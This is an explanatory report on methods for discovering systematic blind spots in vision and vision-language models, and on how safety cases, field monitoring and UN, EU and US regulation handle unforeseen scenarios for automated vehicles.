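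For adult content, the filter had misclassified more than 25% of the submitted pages, compared with 16% of a sample spread evenly across all confidence levels. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. These percentages make the game look more effective than it was, because workers saw the filter's answer before submitting a page and could drop their failed attempts. The severity of the errors is better evidence, because in a quarter of the errors that workers found, the filter had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. A new model could also learn patterns in these errors, so they weren't all isolated cases.

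Google later opened a similar search to the public, according to Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021). Participants looked through a public photo collection for images in 24 categories that a classifier would get wrong, such as an unusual dog breed or a familiar object at a confusing angle. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance by approximating the model's confident answers with simple rules and asking workers to look for exceptions. In the cats and dogs example, a rule might be "white animals are cats", and a worker would look for a white dog.

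Workers who may submit any input can find failures outside the developer's own data. Most automatic methods can't find such failures, but they need far less human effort.

### Choosing which answers to check

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of which images to check. Their method takes all the images that a model has confidently placed in one category, such as "cat", and groups them by similarity in features and confidence scores. It then repeatedly selects a group and takes an image from it for a person to label correctly, until a fixed number of images have been labeled.

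This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player with several machines has to balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying the others. If we ignore the cost of checking and a correction for groups that run out of images, the method picks the group i with the highest value of

ū(i) + √(2 ln N / Nᵢ),

where ū(i) is the share of checks in the group that revealed an error, Nᵢ is the number of checks in the group and N is the total number of checks. Suppose ten checks in group A revealed four errors and two checks in group B revealed none. Group A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10, and group B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58. The next image comes from group B, because two checks are too few to rule it out.

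In one test, the training data contained only black dogs and cats of other colours. The bandit made few checks on a group of white cats and many on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the model had never seen. It did better than random checks and checks of the least confident answers. It also did better than two strategies that selected images unlike the training data, even though only those strategies had access to that data. But the researchers had planted the bias, and they counted any score above 0.65 as confident, which is a low threshold.

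The bandit gets the same reward for a tenth white chihuahua as for the first example of a new problem. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, therefore reward a set of discovered errors for how much of the data it helps to explain. If c(x) is the model's confidence on image x and sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and a discovered error q, the value of the set is

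Σ c(x) · max sim(x, q),

where the sum runs over all images x and the maximum over all discovered errors q. Suppose a network confidently reports "no pedestrian" for 100 images of people in raincoats and 100 of people pushing bicycles at night. Let the confidence be 0.9 everywhere, the similarity 0.8 within each group and zero between the groups. The first raincoat error adds about 72 points and a second adds almost nothing, but the first bicycle error adds another 72.

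On four datasets, the new method scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit. It averaged about 61% of the score of an algorithm that knew where all the errors were. The comparison with the bandit favours the new method, since the bandit was designed to count errors, not to maximise this score. The images each method found are more persuasive than the scores. Most of the bandit's first five were striped cats near a cage, while the new method found a more varied set. However, the new method compared images by their raw pixels, so two photos of the same cat in different positions could count as very different.

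### Embed, cluster, describe

Slice discovery searches labelled data for slices, groups of inputs that share a feature, on which the perception model makes many errors. Nobody has to name the feature in advance. First, a neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. An algorithm then uses the embeddings to find clusters of images with a high error rate. Finally, a person or another model describes what the images in a cluster share.

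d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the embedding from the last hidden layer of the tested model, which holds the numbers it computes just before its answer. They then look for the region where the model does worst. An image with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ|xᵢ − μ|², 0),

where μ is the centre of the "spotlight" and a larger τ makes it narrower. The method chooses μ and τ to maximise Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, the weighted average of the losses ℓᵢ, which measure how wrong each answer is. The weights have to add up to a minimum, which was 2% of the dataset for images. Otherwise the spotlight would shrink to the single worst image. To find another region, the method reduces the losses of the images it has already highlighted and searches again.

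For a model that predicted gender from photographs, the first three spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow or partly covered. For a model trained on English text to judge product reviews, the first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish. Sorting the reviews by loss alone mostly found reviews with the wrong star rating. But on chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues weren't convinced that the method was better than looking at the individual images the model did worst on.

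*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups pictures using embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a sentence describing it similar embeddings. The clustering also uses the true label and the model's answer, so each cluster tends to contain one type of error. To describe a cluster, Domino subtracts the category's average embedding from the cluster's and finds the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result. For a cluster of missed pedestrians in yellow raincoats, subtracting the average for "pedestrian" should leave something close to "yellow raincoat".

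Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases drawn from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a known weak slice, a group of inputs on which the model performs poorly. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

### A weak slice in a good average

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a detector examines 10,000 labelled images with one pedestrian in each.

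| Clothing | Images | Found | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow raincoat | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Anything else | 9,800 | 9,380 | 420 | 95.7% |
| All images | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The overall accuracy barely shows the problem, since it would rise to only 95.7% if the detector were as accurate on raincoats as on other clothing. An engineer who looks at 20 random misses will see about three raincoats and may not consider that significant.

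Suppose the clustering step gathers 100 images that include 70 misses, 60 of them with raincoats. The engineer would notice the raincoats, but might conclude that the detector misses 70% of people who wear them when the true figure is 40%. The cluster overstates the error rate because the algorithm was designed to collect errors. To measure it, the engineer needs new images of people in raincoats, and 100 of them would give it to within about ten percentage points.

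Small clusters can also be coincidence. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians whatever they wear, the chance of four or more misses in a given group of ten images is about 1 in 1,000. An algorithm that compares 10,000 such groups will find about ten with that many misses.

### Tests with planted blind spots

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's blind spots, so it's hard to say how many a method misses. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, solved this by creating blind spots deliberately. They generated images of simple shapes and trained networks to recognise whether a square was present. They mislabelled the training images that contained certain combinations of features, such as a square together with a circle, so the networks learned to fail on those combinations.

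Plumb and colleagues trained 100 such networks with one to three blind spots each, then did something similar with photographs. They also introduced a method, PlaneSpot, which reduces the tested model's embedding to two dimensions before clustering. For the shapes, they counted a planted blind spot as found if clusters with at least 80% of their images from that blind spot together contained at least 80% of its images. For the photographs, both thresholds were 50%.

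| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The best method missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs, despite the more lenient threshold. All the methods did worse when a network had more blind spots, and they often merged several blind spots into one cluster. Most also did worse on blind spots that depended on more features and were therefore rarer, which is a serious weakness in a search for rare dangers.

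The results for shapes are probably too optimistic, because the networks failed on almost every image in a planted blind spot and on almost none outside it, a much sharper contrast than 60% against 95.7%. The results for photographs could be too pessimistic, because those networks may also have had natural blind spots, and a method got no credit for finding them.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

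In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the clusters help people understand a model. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photos and asked them to describe where an object detector does badly. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the detector's errors. The researchers then collected other photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that type of object.

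With Domino, 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Groups that were easy to sum up were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 photos, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the rate for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

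These mistakes can be expensive. Johnson and colleagues describe a company that believes its cars miss stop signs in snow and delays their release in snowy areas. If the detector works just as well in snow, the company has wasted its effort and the real problem remains. The researchers also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 matching photos for each. The omitted descriptions probably included the rarest conditions, which matter most here, so the study provides the least evidence about them.

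### Searching for new images

An engineer can test a suspected weakness on images from outside the existing test data. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, which searches a collection of five billion web images. A user types a description such as "stop sign", CLIP retrieves matching pictures, and the user marks some of the tested model's answers as right or wrong. The next search combines the description with up to three pictures, preferably ones that the model got wrong, so the results move towards whatever causes the failures. A language model also suggests new descriptions to try.

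In a study with 40 participants, AdaVision helped people find nearly twice as many failures as a version without these adjustments. For example, they found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision's descriptions with Domino's by collecting new images for each. A strong image classifier failed on 28% of the images for AdaVision's descriptions and 7% to 9% of those for Domino's. Domino did well in Johnson and colleagues' study, but students wrote the descriptions there, whereas Gao and colleagues used ones that Domino generated automatically. Depending on the version of Domino, a third to more than half of these automatic descriptions made no sense or didn't mention the right object. The 7% to 9% excludes those descriptions. The model Gao and colleagues tested was also more accurate, which left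 fewer errors to cluster.

Training the classifier on 600 of the new images raised its accuracy on the weak groups from 72.6% to 91.2% without reducing its overall accuracy. Training it on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised its accuracy on those groups only to 82.5%.

AdaVision works best for everyday scenes that people photograph. Gao and colleagues warn that retrieval gets worse when a description contains relations between objects. For example, a search for a construction worker holding a stop sign may return workers standing next to signs.

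Image generators can produce scenes that nobody has photographed. Gao and colleagues describe a method by Wiles and colleagues that clusters a model's errors, writes a caption for each cluster and generates more images from the caption. But generated images can contain artefacts that never occur in camera images, and these might cause the model to fail. A team should confirm any failure found this way with real photographs, or at least with a staged scene.

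### Driving cameras and vision-language models

*GH-ESD* (2025) analyses individual objects, because analysing whole images isn't enough for driving. A street scene can contain twenty people, of whom the detector misses one, and an embedding of the whole scene contains little information about that person. The method generates hypotheses about what causes errors, uses a vision-language model to find the parts of images that match, and tests statistically whether the error rate is higher there. It can also handle errors that depend on an object's surroundings. Its benchmark uses real failures of several detectors, labelled by experts, so it is more realistic than one with planted blind spots.

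*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) starts from a description of the operational design domain instead. Its algorithm looks for combinations of the listed attributes on which a model does badly, for example people who are partly hidden at night. Safety engineers can use the results directly because the rest of the safety work uses the same terms. But the algorithm can discover the raincoat only if the description includes clothing colour. *CB-SLICE* (2026) is similarly limited because it explains errors through a set of named concepts. It leaves incomplete or missing concept sets to future work.

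When a vision-language model answers a question about an image, a failure can depend on the picture, the wording or both. In *VLTest* (2026), Duan, Lin and Yang change both inputs together and also test each change alone. A failure that occurs only when both change is a joint failure, caused by the combination. Testing the changes separately ruled out 22.5% of the apparent joint failures. Across eight models, 91 to 197 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests were confirmed. Another vision-language model judged the answers, and human reviewers agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures it confirmed.

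Other tools train a model to ask difficult questions. The trained questioner in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) found 126 failures, while the best alternative found 109. It also tested 11 skills that no alternative tested. *FuzzingRL* (2026) varies its questions along 24 dimensions chosen in advance, so it has the same limit as a search over fixed scenario parameters.

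*Symbal* (2026) looks for mistakes in image captions that recur whenever a certain visual feature is present. It correctly identified them in 63.8% of 420 test datasets, nearly four times as many as the next best method. If a team uses a model to describe its driving recordings, such a mistake could hide the same feature in every recording.

### What the errors and the embedding leave out

All the clustering methods used for slice discovery need examples of the failure. If no image shows a sheet of ice in the air, there are no errors of that kind to cluster. Novelty detection can pick out unusual recordings without labels, and a team can use a checklist such as CV-HAZOP to decide which images to collect.

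Finding a blind spot requires a way to tell when the detector is wrong. Labelling millions of images by hand is expensive, so a team may use a larger network to do it. If both networks miss people in yellow raincoats, the label will be "no pedestrian" and the detector's wrong answer will count as correct. A laser scanner can provide a more independent label, as can a later image from the same drive in which the person is close enough to be unmistakable.

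The choice of embedding matters as much as the choice of parameters does in a scenario search. If dirt on the lens causes missed detections but the embedding mainly reflects what is in the scene, the dirty images are spread over clusters of crossings, car parks and motorways. Each cluster's error rate rises slightly, and none stands out. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that if the available features can't distinguish the errors from other inputs, no method can do better than a blind search.

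If the tested model is biased, its own embedding may hide the problem, as d'Eon and colleagues point out. A network that never learned to represent clothing colour may place a yellow raincoat among quite different images. But the model's own embedding is good at revealing features that the model wrongly relies on, such as colour in the cats and dogs example. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP's advantage over the model's own embedding was much smaller for errors of that kind. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) instead groups inputs by how the training examples influence the model's answers. Running the search with several embeddings is a sensible precaution, although they can all miss the same feature.

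### From a missed object to a collision

In ISO 21448 terms, a blind spot is a functional insufficiency, and the feature that the images share is a triggering condition. But not every error makes a scenario unsafe. For example, if a detector misses a parked car on the far side of a motorway, the error has no consequences.

In the cut-in, suppose the other car has a mattress on its roof, and the camera network detects only 60% of such cars in single images. On a dry road at 100 km/h with a gap of 30 m, as in the dirty-lens example, a collision happens if braking starts 1.1 seconds late. Suppose also that the camera takes ten images per second, no other sensor helps, and the car brakes as soon as it detects the other car once.

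If the misses were independent, the network would have to miss the car 11 times in a row, with a probability of 0.4¹¹, or about 1 in 24,000. But the mattress is in every image, and if the network always detects some of these cars and never detects the others, 40% of these cut-ins end in a collision. An accuracy of 60% is compatible with both results, and the true collision rate is probably somewhere in between. A team therefore has to test the network on continuous recordings, because separate images can't show how long a miss lasts.

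The team can also hide the other car from the driving software for a set time in simulation and make that time a search parameter. This works even in a simulator that supplies exact positions and has no camera images. The team can then find how long a miss has to last to cause a collision and compare this with the misses in its recordings. At a gap of 60 m, for example, the ego vehicle has 41 m to spare, so the network could overlook the car with the mattress for 3.7 seconds before a collision became unavoidable.

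## What can a safety case say about scenarios nobody has thought of?

Someone has to decide whether a car can go on the road, however much it has been tested, and engineers set out the reasons for that decision in a safety case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough to carry passengers in this city", and divide it into narrower claims until each can be supported by a test report, an analysis or a record of past driving.

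Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case. Two companies can therefore both make a sound case and still accept different levels of risk.

### What a clean search contributes

Suppose the team runs 10,000 simulations of the cut-in and finds no violation. At the shortest gaps no car could stop in time, so the team counts a collision only if the reference driver in Regulation 157 would have avoided it. The result supports this claim:

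> In 10,000 runs chosen by the optimiser, software version 4.2 had no collision that the reference driver would have avoided. The runs used version 7 of the simulator, with ego speeds from 60 to 120 km/h, gaps from 5 to 60 m and lateral speeds from 0.3 to 2 m/s. The other vehicle was always a standard passenger car at a constant 60 km/h, the road was dry and the sensors were clean.

The safety case needs four more claims to conclude from this that the car handles cut-ins safely. The simulator has to match the test track closely enough. The search has to be good enough to find a failure if there is one, which the team can check by planting a known defect and running the search again. The car has to run the software version that the team tested. The conditions the team held constant have to either make no difference or rarely take other values.

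The search provides no evidence for that last claim. Writing out the conditions lets a reviewer ask about wet roads and dirty sensors, but the list will include "nothing fell off the other car's roof" only if someone has already thought of falling ice.

### Growing the catalogue

A team can argue about scenarios nobody has thought of by adding to a catalogue of known scenarios until few new ones turn up. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes work under ISO 21448 as building an ever-expanding catalogue. The catalogue is also useful in itself because the team can rerun it on every new software version.

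Slow growth in the catalogue of known failures is weak evidence about unknown scenarios, because the catalogue would also grow slowly if many kinds of failure remained but each was very rare. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving, 10 million miles of road tests and 10 billion simulated miles based on the recordings. A kind of event that occurs on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If the recordings lack it, the simulations probably do too.

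A scenario catalog also grows more slowly when a fleet keeps driving the same streets. A more convincing test would be to predict how many new entries the next million miles will add, preferably miles in a new city, and then check the prediction by driving them.

### Counting miles

The second argument relies on driving without a serious failure. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The 3/p rule of thumb for failure-free events also works for hours, if deaths occur independently at a constant rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the limit therefore takes 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 1,000 days. At an average of 30 mph, the fleet would cover 900 million miles in that time. Showing with the same confidence that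 its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, about one death per 100 million miles, would take 300 million miles without a death.

These are minimum distances, and a good car can easily fail the test. A car as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. After one death, the required distance rises to 474 million miles.

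The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. If the company updates its software every six weeks, the fleet drives about 1.26 million hours on each version. Even if nobody dies in those hours, they show only that the death rate is below 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a limit 24 times the Commission's figure. The company can argue that an update changed little and that miles driven on earlier versions still count, but it can't establish this from the mileage statistics, as Waymo's school-bus defect showed.

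Real-world driving gives better evidence about unlisted factors than any catalogue, but most of those miles are driven only after release. Koopman and Wagner describe this circularity. It resembles Liu and Feng's dilemma zone, except that the developer needs the miles as evidence, not as training data. Koopman and Wagner also warn that a company can accumulate easy miles while avoiding the risky parts of its operational design domain.

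### How practitioners decide that they have tested enough

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who work on automated driving at nine companies in six countries. None reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage or realism is sufficient.

In practice they combine several criteria. Some compare results with requirements set before the campaign, or use coverage measures. Two described waiting until the system's behaviour stays consistent as mileage accumulates. One of these releases software in stages with a mileage target for each, and the other said it was hard to know how much road data is enough. Two rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear, and two said that time and resources limit how much they test.

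One interviewee's company organises its evidence as a safety case, but the interviewee still found "safe enough" difficult to define. The interviewees could expand their catalogues by mining road data and generating scenarios, but they had no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria.

Nine interviews can't show how common these practices are, especially since the researchers found seven of the participants through their own contacts. No participant was based in the United States. The study is still useful evidence that experienced engineers at large manufacturers have no agreed stopping rule.

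### Safeguards that don't need the scenario's name

The third argument is that the car will stay safe, or at least do less harm, even in a scenario that nobody predicted.

The simplest safeguard is to narrow the operating conditions. A company that stays out of the mountains avoids every danger specific to mountains, including unknown ones. Driving more slowly also helps against many dangers, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. But the car has to recognise when it is leaving its permitted conditions. The European Commission's list of conditions the car must recognise includes rain, snow, fog and lane markings, but not road friction. Koopman and Widen add that conditions can change with little warning, so the car also needs a safe response for when it is already outside its permitted conditions.

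A run-time monitor applies novelty detection while the car is driving and raises an alarm when the scene looks unfamiliar. Suppose it checks one scene per second and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000. Each car then has a false alarm every 2.8 hours of driving on average, and the fleet of 3,000 has almost 11,000 a day. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the monitor miss more scenes that really are unfamiliar. The monitor can also miss an unusual arrangement of familiar things, such as a worker holding a stop sign.

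After an alarm, the car can make a fallback stop, which the European rules call a minimal risk manoeuvre. The rules normally limit deceleration to 4 m/s², so stopping from 100 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 96 m. The stationary car can then obstruct other people. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency services recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, which the fire department later raised to 74. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile network and left robotaxis stranded on a street unrelated to the event.

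The car can also call a remote assistant. The table shows how each of Koopman's four conditions for safe remote assistance can fail.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The car knows when to ask | It is confident about an unfamiliar scene and drives on |
| The assistant understands the situation | The live video doesn't show the "road closed" sign that the car passed earlier |
| The assistant has enough time and control | Company policy forbids moving the car remotely |
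| The assistant's mistakes are rare enough | The assistant gets the colour of a traffic light wrong, and the car can't correct the mistake in time |

To meet the second condition, an assistant may need to review what happened before the call, for example to find out whether the car hit a pedestrian who is now on the ground. For the fourth, Koopman wants companies to train, qualify and monitor their assistants.

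A safety case shouldn't treat the monitor, the fallback stop and the assistant as three independent layers of protection. If the monitor misses one unfamiliar scene in five, the other two can't help in those scenes, however reliable they are. Driving more slowly helps even when the monitor misses the scene.

### Monitoring after release

Because the evidence at release is incomplete, Koopman and Wagner want the safety case to include a commitment to keep collecting it. UL 4600 provides for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. Some count past harm, while others, such as the number of near misses, can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

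If the safety case assumes that at most 2% of cut-ins happen on slippery roads, one indicator could be the actual share. Another could be how often the miss distance is at least 5 m shorter than predicted, since such residuals can point to a missing factor. ISO 21448 also includes field monitoring, and Koopman and Wagner would like a more explicit link between that monitoring and the original release decision.

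Koopman and Wagner call their approach "positive trust balance". The more familiar "positive risk balance" means that the car is safer than a human driver. At release, they would require a reasonable expectation of acceptable safety, based on as much testing as practicable, while accepting that much uncertainty remains. In return, the developer must follow sound engineering practice, investigate every incident and near miss, and maintain a strong safety culture. They reject the argument that a company can release a poor system because updates will fix it later.

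Counting near misses can shorten the wait. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every death (a made-up figure). The limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour then corresponds to 10⁻⁵ near misses per hour, and 300,000 hours without a near miss would support it. The fleet of 3,000 cars drives that many hours in ten days.

The shortcut depends on the ratio being the same for kinds of failure that nobody has seen. If the software counts only close approaches to other vehicles, it won't record a sheet of ice landing beside the car as a near miss. Prompt repairs don't always work, as the continuing school-bus violations showed. Other road users, who never agreed to it, also bear the risk while the company gains confidence. The approach is reasonable for a small pilot with slow cars, but much harder to justify for a large fleet whose near-miss data outsiders can't check.

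### Which risks count, and how much is acceptable?

Koopman and Widen argue that the definition of safety is too narrow for driverless cars. ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people. In practice, companies assess that harm one hazard at a time, and the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the total. ISO 21448 assumes that developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before release. Both standards carry over assumptions from vehicles with a human driver, who could decide when conditions were too bad to continue.

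Many of Koopman and Widen's examples involve no crash, such as robotaxis blocking emergency crews and dragging downed power lines along a street. Of the fire department's 74 incidents, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Nobody definitively showed that the interference had injured anyone. Koopman and Widen therefore want definitions of safety that also cover operation in an open world, limits that the car enforces itself, effects on the people and services around it, and legal and ethical duties. UL 4600 covers some of this, since it counts damage to property and the environment as losses and strongly recommends adding up the risks.

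A falsification search has to score each simulated run against some requirement. If the only requirement is "no collision", a car that stops in front of a fire engine passes, even when the simulation includes the fire engine. A team can therefore miss an unsafe scenario by leaving out a requirement as well as by leaving out a factor.

The case for accepting some remaining risk is that unknown scenarios will always remain, and people are already exposed to the risks of human driving. The European rules define unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of human-driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. If a fleet had half the human death rate, about five more people would die for every billion miles that people drove instead.

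That is a strong argument for a company that can show the lower rate, but an average can hide a serious danger to one group. The European rules therefore require evidence both that overall risk doesn't increase and that each safety-relevant scenario has been addressed. DGITM (2023), the transport directorate of the French government, asks how a limited selection of scenarios can be consistent with a numerical target for all events. For scenarios that nobody has listed, only the overall target can apply, and most of the evidence for it has to come from real driving.

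### What regulators require

In June 2026, the UN adopted Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They require a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no numerical performance targets.

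Manufacturers must explain how the scenarios they select cover "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This sensible legal standard can include things that a team forgot. A company could hardly call ice on a car roof unforeseeable in a country with cold winters. But the standard doesn't provide a way to find what nobody foresaw. A proposed amendment from June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. That would help an assessor find omitted factors such as friction. The first UN texts don't address remote assistance or a taxonomy for operational design domains. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists both as topics for later work.

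The European rules are more specific. The 2022 text sets out a minimum set of scenarios and requires manufacturers to generate others for reasonably foreseeable critical situations, document their method and include failures of remote assistance. Parameter values for critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those in existing databases. The manufacturer also has to satisfy the approval authority that the car remains under safe control in conditions that nobody tested but that can occur in the operational design domain. The listed hazards include lost cargo, so a team that followed the text closely might well think of the ice.

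Under the same rules, a manufacturer can hardly assume a dry road by default in cut-ins. At a speed difference of 40 km/h, the car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is above 1.18 seconds when the other vehicle enters its lane, whatever the environmental conditions. This threshold assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s². On a road that allows only 2.5 m/s², a car that only brakes would need about 2.5 seconds. The manufacturer therefore has to find another way to avoid the collision, exclude such roads or justify different values. The Commission amended the rules in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026) reports that the amendment removed limits on the number of vehicles that can receive approval, which makes mass production of self-parking systems possible.

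In March 2026, Sidley reported that the United States had no equivalent federal regulation. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the existing federal standards mostly consist of tests for specific safety features. The UN text doesn't automatically change this, and Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not adopt it into its own regulations. NHTSA can order a recall when it finds an unreasonable risk, so it usually learns of an unknown scenario through an incident. The agency is seeking to renew its incident-reporting requirement for automated vehicles for three years, in a version it describes as less burdensome and more focused on safety-critical information.

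Federal policy may still move closer to the UN approach. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a document to the UN working group with potential chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).
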